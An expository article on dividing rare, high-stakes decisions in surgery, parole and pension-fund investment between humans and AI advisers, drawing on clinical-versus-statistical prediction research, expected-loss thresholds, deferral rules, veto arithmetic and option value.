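# Dividing rare, high-stakes decisions between humans and AI advisers in medicine, law and investment

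## What it means to leave a decision with a human or an AI adviser

Allocating decision authority between humans and AI means settling who makes the final choice when an AI system can recommend one. Economists treat this as a problem of organisation, and psychologists have debated an older form of it, whether experts or formulas predict better. For frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show a customer, a company can try both arrangements and compare the results within weeks. Such a quick comparison isn't possible when decisions are rare and mistakes do great harm, so a poor arrangement can last for years before anyone has the evidence to notice.

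A patient with a rare tumour and the surgeon treating it must choose between an operation that may kill or disable the patient and waiting, during which the tumour may spread. A parole board must decide whether to release a prisoner early, when a mistake could lead to a violent crime or keep someone in prison for years without need. A pension fund's investment committee must decide whether to buy a whole company with money that pays for pensions and that the fund cannot quickly get back. Suppose that in each case an AI system has gone through the material and recommends an answer.

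### Authority, advice and stakes

*Decision authority* is the right to make the final choice. An adviser without that right can still have almost all the influence over the choice. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how parole worked in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. Prison staff, an analyst and an interviewer reported in turn, and the parole board had ultimate responsibility for the decision. Between October 1977 and May 1978 the board made final decisions in 743 cases, and all but one matched the interviewer's recommendation. The board may have weighed each case and happened to agree, but an outsider could have predicted almost all its rulings from the interviewer's recommendations alone. An organisation that replaced the interviewer with an AI system could truthfully report that humans still made every decision, even if they almost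 always did what the system recommended.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an organisation that first gives the final say to a human or an AI. The human then chooses how hard to investigate. The side without the final say reports what it has found, and the other side picks an option, following that report if it has found nothing itself. Who has the final say therefore changes the result only when both sides have found an option they prefer and the options differ. If the AI finds one in 80% of cases and the human, independently, in 60%, both find one in 48%. In the other 52%, it makes no difference who has the final say.

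An *AI adviser* is an AI system that recommends a choice to a human, who may accept or reject it. An *override* is a rejection. *Strong advice* is advice that is, on average, at least as accurate as the human who receives it. The same recommendation can therefore be strong advice to a patient who has no experience of the disease and weak advice to a surgeon who has removed forty such tumours.

An adviser that is more accurate on average can still be worse at predicting a particular outcome. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees that the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928. Burgess counted how many of 21 recorded factors were favorable or unfavorable for each prisoner, and compared this tally with the forecasts of three prison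 psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. A parole board should therefore prefer the tally if it mainly fears failures, but has less reason to if it mainly fears holding harmless people.

A *high-stakes decision* is one in which a single mistake does large harm that is hard to undo. High stakes alone do not determine who should decide. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from CISR, a management research centre at MIT, sorts business decisions by risk and ambiguity. Risk covers the consequences of a mistake and how easily the company can reverse it, while ambiguity depends on how clearly the data determine the answer. The briefing favours automating high-risk decisions that have a clear answer, within limits that humans set and monitor. Its example is a New Zealand telephone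 company whose leaders decided that it could never get a customer's price wrong. When a high-risk decision is ambiguous, the briefing recommends that humans lead.

Surgery, parole and the purchase all belong in that last group. However, the scheme is based on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, so it reflects what managers find sensible and does not measure whether human leadership leads to fewer mistakes. It also does not separately consider how often a decision comes up.

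### Three kinds of rarity

A *low-frequency decision* comes up so rarely that its results take a long time to show who decides well. People who call a decision rare may mean that a particular decision-maker seldom faces it, that hardly anyone ever faces it, or that it seldom turns out badly. Each of these has different consequences for the choice between a human and an AI.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 hospitals each perform the operation 15 times a year and that 2% of the patients die of it. A patient faces the choice once in a lifetime, but it is routine for the health system, which faces it 3,000 times a year. There are 60 deaths a year across all the hospitals, but only about one every three years at any single hospital. A surgical team could therefore perform the operation every month and still have almost no evidence of its own about what makes it fatal.

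A prisoner comes before a parole board a few times at most, while the Pennsylvania board made more than 90 decisions a month. Dawes and colleagues report that about a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, though "failure" ranged from technical violations of the rules to new crimes. Grave violence, the outcome that makes parole a high-stakes decision, accounts for only part of that quarter.

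Deciding only once is a poor reason to ignore statistics. Grove and Meehl imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, using one of two six-chamber revolvers. One revolver holds a single cartridge and the other holds five. The odds have no chance to average out over repeated plays, yet nobody would be indifferent between the revolvers. The same reasoning applies to a patient's single choice, although a patient who chooses only once has no personal record against which to check the advice.

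Rarity across the whole world is a more serious obstacle, because it removes the cases from which a human or an AI could learn. It is also hard to define. A pension fund may buy a whole company once in several years while other investors buy companies all the time, so whether its decision is rare worldwide depends on which of those purchases count as the same decision. Statisticians call this the choice of a reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class that still has enough cases to give stable frequencies. Grove and Meehl object that stability is a matter of degree, and point out that just ten yes-or-no facts divide cases into 1,024 groups. The 3,000 operations would then come to about three per group, and adding enough details would make any case unprecedented.

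### Four arrangements

There are four basic ways to place the final say. The table applies them to parole.

| Arrangement | Who makes the final choice | In a parole case |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The human | The board reads the file and rules, with no AI system involved |
| Human advised by AI | The human | The board sees a recommendation and may override it |
| AI alone | The AI | The system's answer takes effect without a human's approval |
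| Cases split | The human in some cases, the AI in others | The system releases clear low-risk prisoners, and the board rules on the rest |

The second row is the usual form of *human-in-the-loop*, in which a human must approve or make each decision that an AI informs. In the third row, humans may still supply information, as they do in the model of Athey and colleagues when the AI holds authority. The fourth row needs a rule for which cases go to humans and which to the AI. Humans can fix the rule in advance, or the AI can hand over cases when its confidence is low, which is called *deferral*. Whoever writes this rule has a good deal of authority, even if they decide none of the cases themselves.

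Dividing decisions between humans and formulas predates modern AI. Dawes and colleagues describe an example from the psychology department at the University of Oregon. A formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants the graduate admissions committee rejected, without excluding anyone it accepted. The department let the formula reject low scorers and had the committee judge everyone else. To test the rule, Robyn Dawes secretly passed the committee some low scorers who seemed to have special strengths. None received a rating high enough for a real chance of admission. Since the applicants turned away never enrolled, the test could show that the formula agreed with the committee but not that those applicants would have done badly.

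### Clinical against statistical prediction

The oldest body of evidence compares the human alone with a formula alone. Psychologists call it *clinical* prediction when a person weighs the facts informally, and *statistical* or *mechanical* prediction when a fixed procedure combines them. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison prominent with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. About 20 studies existed by then. Grove and Meehl later found that the formula had equalled or beaten the human in all of them, after correcting one study that Meehl had first scored in the clinicians' favour.

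Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl had given an earlier account of the same project, with 136 studies, in which they counted a gap as decisive if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies and humans in eight, and the other 64 were roughly level. The eight studies had no subject or profession in common. The humans always had at least the information that the formula used, and in most studies they had more. Their experience made little or no difference.

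Some of these studies come close to the three cases. In the Pennsylvania data, none of the interviewers' ratings predicted how parolees behaved (the largest correlation was 0.06). A formula using three facts about the prisoner's record reached 0.22, which is still poor. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists scored biopsy slides on nine features and also rated overall severity. Their overall rating had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula built from their nine scores had a modest one, because the pathologists saw features that mattered but combined them badly. The nearest evidence for investment is on predicting bankruptcy, where bank loan officers picked out failing firms with 74% accuracy and a formula did so with 82%.

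This evidence is harder to apply to rare, high-stakes decisions. Researchers can compare a human with a formula only where many cases have known outcomes, so few studies cover very rare decisions. The studies also concern forecasts, and although a formula can estimate the chance of a new crime, it cannot determine how much risk justifies another year in prison. Nearly half the studies were ties, which Grove and Meehl count in the formula's favor because it generally costs less. That is a reasonable way to break ties in routine screening, but it matters little when buying a company, because a week of the committee's time costs almost nothing compared with the purchase price.

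### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for letting people override a formula. In Grove and Meehl's retelling, a sociologist has a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema, and it gives a certain professor a 0.84 probability of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, and it would be foolish to follow it in this case. Each such fact is rare, but there are many different kinds, and together they may affect a sizeable share of cases.

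Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to show that a human who scores no better than a formula overall is right in at most half of their disagreements. Suppose each makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and they agree on 800. They score the same on those 800, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 200. If the human is right on 90 of these and the formula on 110, the human finishes 20 correct answers behind. The human's total was no better than the formula's in nearly all the studies, but people remember only the overrides that saved a case.

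The argument is slightly weaker than it seems. In many disagreements, the human has no special fact and has simply weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Grove and Meehl concede that good broken-leg overrides, which do rest on such a fact, could be hidden among these more common inconsistencies, and that banning them might make human judgment even worse. They tentatively suggest a high threshold for overriding, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it.

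The original example of a person in a cast is convincing because anyone can verify the cast and everyone knows how it limits movement. A surgeon who learns that this morning's scan shows a tumour wrapped around a major artery has evidence that is nearly as strong, as does an investment committee that learns the target company has just lost its largest customer. A parole board member who senses real remorse does not, because both the remorse and its bearing on future crime are guesses.

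### An adviser that can read the whole file

Meehl's formulas used a few coded facts. A general AI model, trained on a broad range of material rather than for one forecast, can read the entire medical record, prison file or set of company accounts, including details the formulas left out, such as a hip cast recorded in the notes. It can also prompt the user for missing information.

This overturns an assumption behind the old studies, since Dawes and colleagues could find none in which the human knew only part of what the model knew. With a general model, that situation may become common, and the decisive fact may be on a page that the model has processed but the committee hasn't read. Research in intensive care suggests how a human's information advantage can shrink. Doctors who had examined their patients predicted survival better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, possibly because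 they noticed things at the bedside that the system lacked. Its successor, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did. Humans still have an advantage in knowing things that nobody has recorded and the model's questions don't cover, such as how tissue feels under the hand or what a seller let slip over dinner.

A human who knows a fact the AI adviser lacks can now supply it and ask again, which was impossible with a printed table. If the recommendation changes, the problem was missing information. If it stays the same, the human and the adviser disagree about how much the fact matters, and unaided human judgment has a poor record on that kind of question. This check works only if the model doesn't change its recommendation merely because someone pushes back.

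The formulas' track record does not automatically apply to the new advisers, though. Grove and Meehl counted a prediction as mechanical only if the procedure gave precisely reproducible results, and they warned that "a computer-printed interpretation is not de facto a statistical prediction procedure". A general model that reads a file and writes a reasoned recommendation weighs the facts in a way nobody fixed beforehand, and it may answer differently when the same file is worded differently. In that respect it is closer to Meehl's clinician than to his formula. Its advice has to be judged by its own results on the task in question, which researchers have begun to collect for medical diagnosis.

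A general model can also shape the question. A parole formula only estimates a prisoner's risk, while a general model may propose release under supervision, a course of drugs before surgery, or a minority stake instead of the whole company. MIT CISR separates framing a decision from acting on it and learning from it, and it assigns the framing of ambiguous, high-risk decisions to human executives. If an AI adviser drafts all three options that an investment committee votes on, the committee still has full decision authority but has given up much of its influence over what it can choose.

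## Comparing the expected cost of human and AI mistakes

The usual measure for comparing these arrangements is *expected loss*, which is the harm from each possible mistake multiplied by its probability, added up. For the patient with the rare tumour, the surgeon could make two mistakes. He or she may operate on a tumour that would never have spread (a false positive) or leave alone one that does spread (a false negative). *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* uses the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as a needless invasive procedure. The table below uses the same weights.

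| | The tumour would spread | The tumour would not spread |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | No mistake: 0 | Needless operation: 1 |
| Leave it alone | Missed cancer: 4 | No mistake: 0 |

Each cost is the harm over and above that of the right choice, so a necessary operation counts as zero however unpleasant it is. If *p* is the probability that the tumour would spread, leaving it alone has an expected loss of 4 × *p*, and operating has one of 1 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 0.2, and above that the surgeon should operate. For any other pair of costs, the same algebra gives the action threshold:

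threshold = false-positive cost ÷ (false-positive cost + false-negative cost)

It can therefore be right to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Likewise, a patient whose tumour has a 30% chance of spreading should have the operation, given these costs. *The threshold model revisited* describes medicine's version of the formula, the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer. Thresholds vary widely between diseases. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near-certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

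Elkan also warns against measuring different missed opportunities from different baselines. Suppose a good purchase gains the pension fund 1 and a bad one loses it 5. The fund should buy only if the company is more than 83% likely to be good (5 ÷ 6). A committee that counts the gain twice, as a benefit of buying and as a cost of not buying, will buy if the likelihood is above 71% (5 ÷ 7).

The threshold also explains some overrides that look stubborn. Standard learning methods maximise the number of correct predictions, which, as Elkan notes, amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. An AI adviser trained this way would recommend against operating on a tumour with a 30% chance of spreading. A surgeon with no extra information about the tumour would still be right to operate. Asking the AI adviser for a probability instead of a recommendation removes this kind of disagreement. This requires good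 *calibration*, which means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 30% of the tumours that the system gives a 30% chance of spreading should spread.

### When the AI should hand a case over

A classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories, can decline to answer. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for a yes-or-no question in which an error costs 1 and declining costs *c*. The system should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answer no if it is below *c*, and decline in between. If *c* is 0.2, it answers yes above 80% and no below 20%. If declining costs at least half as much as an error, the system should always answer, because even a coin toss is wrong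 only half the time.

Unequal costs mean that the middle band is not centred on 50%. In the tumour example, suppose that handing the case to someone else costs 0.4. Leaving the tumour alone has the lowest expected cost when 4 × *p* is below 0.4, which means *p* is below 10%. Operating has the lowest expected cost when *p* is above 60%, and the system should hand over the cases in between.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because an estimate only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary. With *c* at 0.2, a system that estimates the probability of a yes at 88% gives the same answer as one that estimates it at 96%. The objection is stronger for rare tumours, where the difference between an estimate of 9% and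 one of 15% may depend on a handful of past patients.

A more serious problem is that Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to handing over a case, as if whoever received it always did equally well. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace that penalty with the human's own chance of error in the case, and allow for a human who has information that the model lacks. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, include a penalty for consulting the human, so the AI hands over a case when its expected loss exceeds the human's by at least that penalty.

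An AI's uncertainty alone is a poor reason to send a case to a human. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right about a very rare tumour, and the only available surgeon, who has never seen one, has a 55% chance. The AI should keep the case. With a more familiar tumour, the AI may be right 95% of the time but should still hand over to a surgeon who is right 98% of the time, if the extra accuracy is worth the surgeon's time. Engineers have built algorithms that use past human decisions to learn when to hand over a case, but a hospital that performs an operation 15 times a year has few such decisions to learn from.

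### What a human veto has to achieve

A human in the loop sees every case, not only those that the AI hands over. When there are only two options, an override either corrects wrong advice or spoils right advice. The veto lowers expected loss only if

errors caught × cost of each > good advice rejected × cost of each

and the left side must also cover the human's time if that is expensive.

Suppose an AI adviser is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer with a veto catches half of its errors but rejects 2% of its correct advice. In 100 cases, the AI makes two errors on average. The reviewer prevents one of them but creates 1.96 new errors by overturning correct advice. The total rises from 2 to 2.96, so the veto is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents are, on average, at least about twice as harmful as those it creates.

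This reviewer's veto does harm even though they accept 98% of the good advice. The AI makes 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so rejecting 2% of the correct ones produces about one mistaken override for every wrong recommendation. Whether the veto helps or harms depends heavily on how accurate the AI is, as the next table shows for the same reviewer.

| AI's error rate | Errors prevented per 100 cases | Errors created per 100 cases | Break-even cost of an AI error (reviewer's error = 1) |
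|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.00 | 1.80 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 2.50 | 1.90 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.98 | 3.96 |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 1.99 | 7.96 |

If all errors are equally harmful, this reviewer helps as long as the AI is wrong in more than about 4% of cases. A hospital that adopted the veto for a mediocre system would have to reconsider it after upgrading to a more accurate one. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who still caught half the errors would do more harm than good if they rejected more than about one in 200 correct recommendations.

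A reviewer can catch many errors without improving accuracy if it also rejects correct answers. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models reviewed answers that a model then revised. Self-review caught the largest share of errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. Self-review needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the other reviewer. Self-review did little damage only because the revising model kept its original answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections. If it had changed all 18 answers, accuracy would have fallen below the level without any review. Decisions made by a human with final authority lack this protection,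 because every override takes effect.

Those reviewers were AI systems and the counts are small, so the rates can't be applied to surgeons or parole boards. However, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found a similar pattern with human participants. Across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time, the more accurate arrangement was the one in which people rejected less of its wrong advice.

A veto often only lets people block what an AI recommends. An investment committee, for example, may stop a purchase that the AI recommends but never see the companies that it turned down. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations that require two people to approve a project with those that require only one. Suppose half of 100 companies are good buys, and two judges each independently approve 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If both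 must approve, the fund buys 32 good companies and 4.5 bad ones on average. If either can approve, it buys 48 good and 25.5 bad. When a good purchase gains as much as a bad one loses, requiring both approvals is better, with a net gain of 27.5 times the loss on one bad purchase, compared with 22.5 for a single approval. When a good purchase gains twice as much as a bad one loses, a single approval is better, with a net gain of 70.5 times that loss, compared with 59.5.

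In Sah and Stiglitz's analysis, a second approval is worth requiring if projects that get one yes and one no are, on average, worth rejecting. It is more valuable when bad projects outnumber good ones and when losses are large relative to gains. Both may well be true of buying whole companies with pension money.

Their model assumes that the two judges err independently and tell each other only yes or no. A committee that has read the AI's reasoning may repeat its errors, which makes the second approval worth less. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applies the theory to humans and AI, and points out that engineers can set an AI's balance between the two kinds of error, while it is hard to train people to a particular balance. A fund that kept a human veto could therefore let the AI propose more companies than it would if the AI had the final say, since the committee would reject some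 of the bad ones.

### Why high stakes alone do not favour the human

High stakes alone are not a reason for a human to decide, although many people feel they are. Elkan states that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decision unchanged, because it only changes the unit of account, like restating a price in dimes instead of dollars. If every mistake in the first veto example does ten times as much harm, the reviewer prevents harm worth 10.0 and creates harm worth 19.6, so the veto still creates almost twice as much harm as it prevents.

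Higher stakes do make review cheap by comparison. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition for checking data that software has extracted from documents. Review has the lower expected loss if and only if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

where *q* is the probability that the AI is right, *r* is the probability of an error after review, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a $2,000 review leaves a 3% chance of error. If an error costs $50,000, accepting the AI's answer loses $2,500 on average and reviewing it loses $3,500. If an error costs $500,000, the figures are $25,000 and $17,000, so the review is worth paying for. But if the AI is right 98% of the time, no stakes are high enough to justify this review, because the reviewer leaves more errors than the AI makes.

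High stakes are thus a good reason to pay for a second scan or an outside valuation, if it reduces errors. MIT CISR advises that humans should lead when a high-risk decision is ambiguous. The case for human leadership there has to rest on the ambiguity rather than the high stakes, because nobody can be confident of *q* when the data do not determine the answer.

The scaling argument holds only if all the costs grow in proportion, and often they don't. A pension fund can recover from losing 1% of its assets, but losing 60% may leave it unable to pay pensions, which is more than 60 times as bad. Wrongly refusing an investment of the same size costs it only the missed profit. The damage also grows disproportionately if many funds rely on one model and all make the same mistake. In such cases the ratio between the costs changes, which affects who should decide.

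The ratio can matter a great deal in parole decisions. Suppose the AI recommends 100 releases, two of which would lead to grave violence, and the board has the skill of the reviewer above. On average, the board blocks one of the two dangerous releases and keeps 1.96 harmless people in prison. If it counts holding a harmless person as one unit of harm and releasing a dangerous person as nine, it prevents 9 units and causes 1.96. Now suppose the AI recommends keeping 100 people in prison and is wrong about two of them. With the same skill, the board frees one harmless person and 1.96 dangerous ones, so it prevents 1 unit of harm and causes about 17.6. On these figures, the board should be able to block a release that the AI recommends but not to order one that the AI opposes.

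### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Each case so far has offered two options, but a decision-maker can often postpone the choice and learn more. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 to build, none of it recoverable, and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 on average, so the textbook rule is to build, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 on average.

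The $86 difference is the value of keeping the choice open. It disappears if the offer is now or never, and it shrinks as delay becomes more expensive. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) found a similar value in decisions about land, where development is permanent but preservation leaves both options open. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the investment version in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) shows that the two values are mathematically the same. Each is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, minus the result of committing beforehand to whatever looks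 best on average. This difference does not depend on a dislike of risk, and it cannot be negative, since a person who learns nothing useful can still make the original choice.

The tumour table can include postponing as a third option. With a 30% chance of spread, the expected loss is 0.7 for operating now and 1.2 for leaving the tumour alone. Suppose a scan in three months would show for certain which kind of tumour it is, and the delay would cause a loss of 1 if it is the kind that spreads. Postponing then has an expected loss of 0.3. Operating now is better if the loss from delay exceeds about 2.3.

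This suggests giving the human a right to postpone decisions instead of a right to overrule them. The reviewer from the first veto example would then stop 1.00 error per 100 cases and delay 1.96 correct decisions. If a delay does a tenth as much harm as an error, the reviewer prevents 1.00 unit of harm and causes about 0.3, because all 2.96 cases are delayed. The right to postpone is therefore a useful safeguard where the veto made matters worse, but only if the delay brings something that settles the question, such as a scan or an audit.

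OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise makes the opportunity to learn a condition for this value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. It also notes that irreversible effects can occur on both sides. A harmless prisoner, for example, never gets back the months a parole board spends waiting for another report. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, identify a further limit of Arrow and Fisher's analysis, which assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone acted. A parole board learns little about how a prisoner will behave outside until the prisoner is released, and a buyer discovers some of a company's problems only after the purchase. Supervised release or a minority stake may be better than waiting, because each yields information and is easier to undo than unconditional release or a full purchase.

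*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Reversibility is a sensible guide to when to pause for a human decision. Reducing approvals is harder to apply to rare decisions, because an AI that advises on one company purchase every few years will take decades to prove reliable from that record alone.

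### When people dispute the costs

The board chose the nine-to-one ratio in the parole example. A prisoner's family would probably choose a lower ratio and a victim's family a higher one. The rule cannot determine who is right, but it can show whether their disagreement affects the decision. In the first veto example, the rule favors the veto whenever an AI error is more than 1.96 times as bad as a reviewer's error, so someone who puts the ratio at three and someone who puts it at thirty can both support the veto.

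Medical researchers do something similar in decision-curve analysis, which scores a prediction model over a range of thresholds. At a threshold of *p*, one false negative counts as much as (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* false positives, as *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* explains. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* concentrates on thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30. A missed cancer counts as much as 19 needless referrals for further checks at 0.05, and about 2.3 at 0.30. Over most of that range, the model did better than referring every sample or referring none.

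The same method works for comparing a parole board with an AI. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the board releases 30 dangerous prisoners and holds 200 harmless ones, while the AI releases 40 and holds 120. The AI has the lower expected loss if a dangerous release is less than eight times as bad as holding a harmless person. Before arguing about that ratio, the parties should check how the AI performs with a stricter threshold for release. If it can also keep dangerous releases down to 30 while holding only 150 harmless people, it has a lower expected loss than the board whatever the ratio.

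That last comparison works even when people cannot put the harms on one scale, because it compares each kind only with itself. A patient who cannot say how many years of life the use of a hand is worth can still reject a plan that offers less of both. When neither arrangement is better on every count, a parole authority could cap dangerous releases at, say, 30 per 1,000 cases, and then hold as few people as the cap allows. The authority doesn't have to state how many detentions it would accept to prevent one dangerous release, but the cap implies a limit. If cutting dangerous releases from 30 to 29 would keep 12 more harmless people in prison, an authority that keeps the cap at 30 has judged that preventing one dangerous release does not justify 12 such detentions.

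Estimating the probability and setting the threshold are therefore separate tasks, and different people or systems can do them. An AI adviser may be the best judge of whether a tumour will spread, but the patient has the strongest claim to set the threshold, because either mistake would harm the patient. In a parole case, wrongly refusing release harms the prisoner, while wrongly granting it harms a future victim, so someone who answers to both, such as a legislature, has to set the threshold.

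## Training and testing an AI adviser when cases are few

Expected loss depends on error rates, which are hard to estimate when a decision is rare. Developers have few cases on which to train an AI adviser, and the hospital, parole board or fund that wants to use it has few on which to test it.

### What a specialised model loses

A specialised model learns one task from past cases of that task, as the parole formulas did. A rule of thumb in medical statistics is to use at most one predictive factor for every ten bad outcomes in the data. For the operation that 200 hospitals each perform 15 times a year, with 60 deaths a year in total, one year of records from all the hospitals would support a formula with six factors. A single hospital, with an average of 0.3 deaths a year, would need about 33 years of records to support a formula with one factor.

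A model with more factors than the data can support will *overfit*, which means it learns coincidences in the old cases as if they were patterns. If all three patients who died at a hospital had blood group B, the model may treat that blood group as a risk factor for death. It then predicts outcomes well for the cases it learned from and badly for new ones.

With few cases, an AI adviser's calibration is also worse, and errors in it are hard to detect. If an adviser correctly gives each of 20 tumours a 10% chance of spreading, there is still a 12% chance that none spreads and a 13% chance that at least four do. A developer who adjusts the model to fit either result will make its estimates less accurate.

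Some kinds of case may be missing from the training data. If one patient in 50 has a form of the tumour that needs a different operation, a set of 40 training cases has a 45% chance of including none. A model trained on a set without any will give such patients the usual advice, probably with the same level of confidence as in other cases.

### How far general models escape the shortage

A general model can learn about a disease from textbooks, case reports and genetic databases, much as a doctor can recognise one they have only read about. Rare-disease diagnosis is a good test of how well this works, because researchers have collected thousands of confirmed cases of diseases that any one clinic almost never sees. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems lists of patients' findings, such as seizures or short stature, and counted how often each system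 ranked the correct diagnosis first.

| System | Diseases affecting at least 1 in 100,000 people | Rarer diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small models that a hospital could run itself | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five models adapted to medicine | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general model, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Lookup program | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, a clinical tool that ranks genes instead of diseases | 21.2% | 13.3% |

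The lookup program compares the patient's findings with written profiles of 8,553 diseases, without using a language model. A profile can be complete even if only a few people have ever had the disease, which may be why the program's accuracy fell so little. Its exact accuracy is uncertain, though, because curators used some of the same publications for the profiles and the test cases. A stricter correction for this overlap puts its accuracy on the rarer diseases as low as 5.2%.

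Size helped the language models much more than medical training did. In the one pair that differed only in medical training, the medical version did slightly worse on the rarer diseases (3.6% against 4.6%). Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy by about two percentage points on the cases it answered both ways. Stronger general models now exist, so accuracy on the rarer diseases may already be higher, but a model that loses more than half its accuracy as diseases become rarer is still partly limited by the shortage of cases.

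Specialised training can even hide the problem. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, combined 15 studies and found that the systems named the right disease first in 43% of cases on average. One of them, a specially trained model called MINT, was right 47.6% of the time on diseases that had appeared in its training and 7.0% of the time on diseases that had not. A general model that looked up reference material scored 13.8% on the unfamiliar diseases. MINT had mostly learned to recognise particular diseases, so its average score would depend on how often a clinic saw them.

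Letting a model look things up is the most promising remedy. In the same review, systems with added help such as retrieval or extra training averaged 52.5%, compared with 35.4% for models on their own. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026) describes DeepRare, which connects a language model to more than 40 specialised tools and current reference sources. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports that DeepRare was right on the first attempt in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for physicians. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found that general language models did worse than older lookup tools, but DeepRare combines the two approaches. Its accuracy ranged from 29% to 73% between test collections, so a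 clinic can't assume its own results will match the average.

Deferring cases to humans cannot make up for an adviser's low accuracy. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model with 4.6% accuracy, which gets 46 of 1,000 cases right. If it answers only the 100 cases in which it is most confident and hands over the rest, at most 46 of those answers can be correct, even if the 100 include every case it would get right. In practice, the small models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and it was far too high on the rarer diseases.

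Diagnosis is also only part of the surgeon's problem. A general model can learn from a textbook how a rare tumour looks and why it spreads, but not the death rate of an operation that surgeons have performed 30 times, because nobody knows that rate precisely.

### What substitutes for outcomes measure

The correct diagnosis usually becomes known eventually, but a parole board never learns how the prisoners it held would have behaved, and a fund may wait ten years to learn whether a purchase was wise. Developers who lack outcome data use experts' opinions, simulated cases or expert-written marking schemes instead.

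Expert labels are quick to collect, but a model trained on them learns to agree with the experts. In the Hodgkin's disease study, an AI system could have matched the pathologists' overall severity ratings perfectly and still been useless for predicting survival. If graded against those ratings, a system that predicted survival better than the pathologists would have been marked down wherever it improved on them. The pathologists' scores for separate features were more useful, because they could be weighted using actual survival times. When a few outcomes are known, it is therefore more useful to have experts score the features of each case than rate the case overall.

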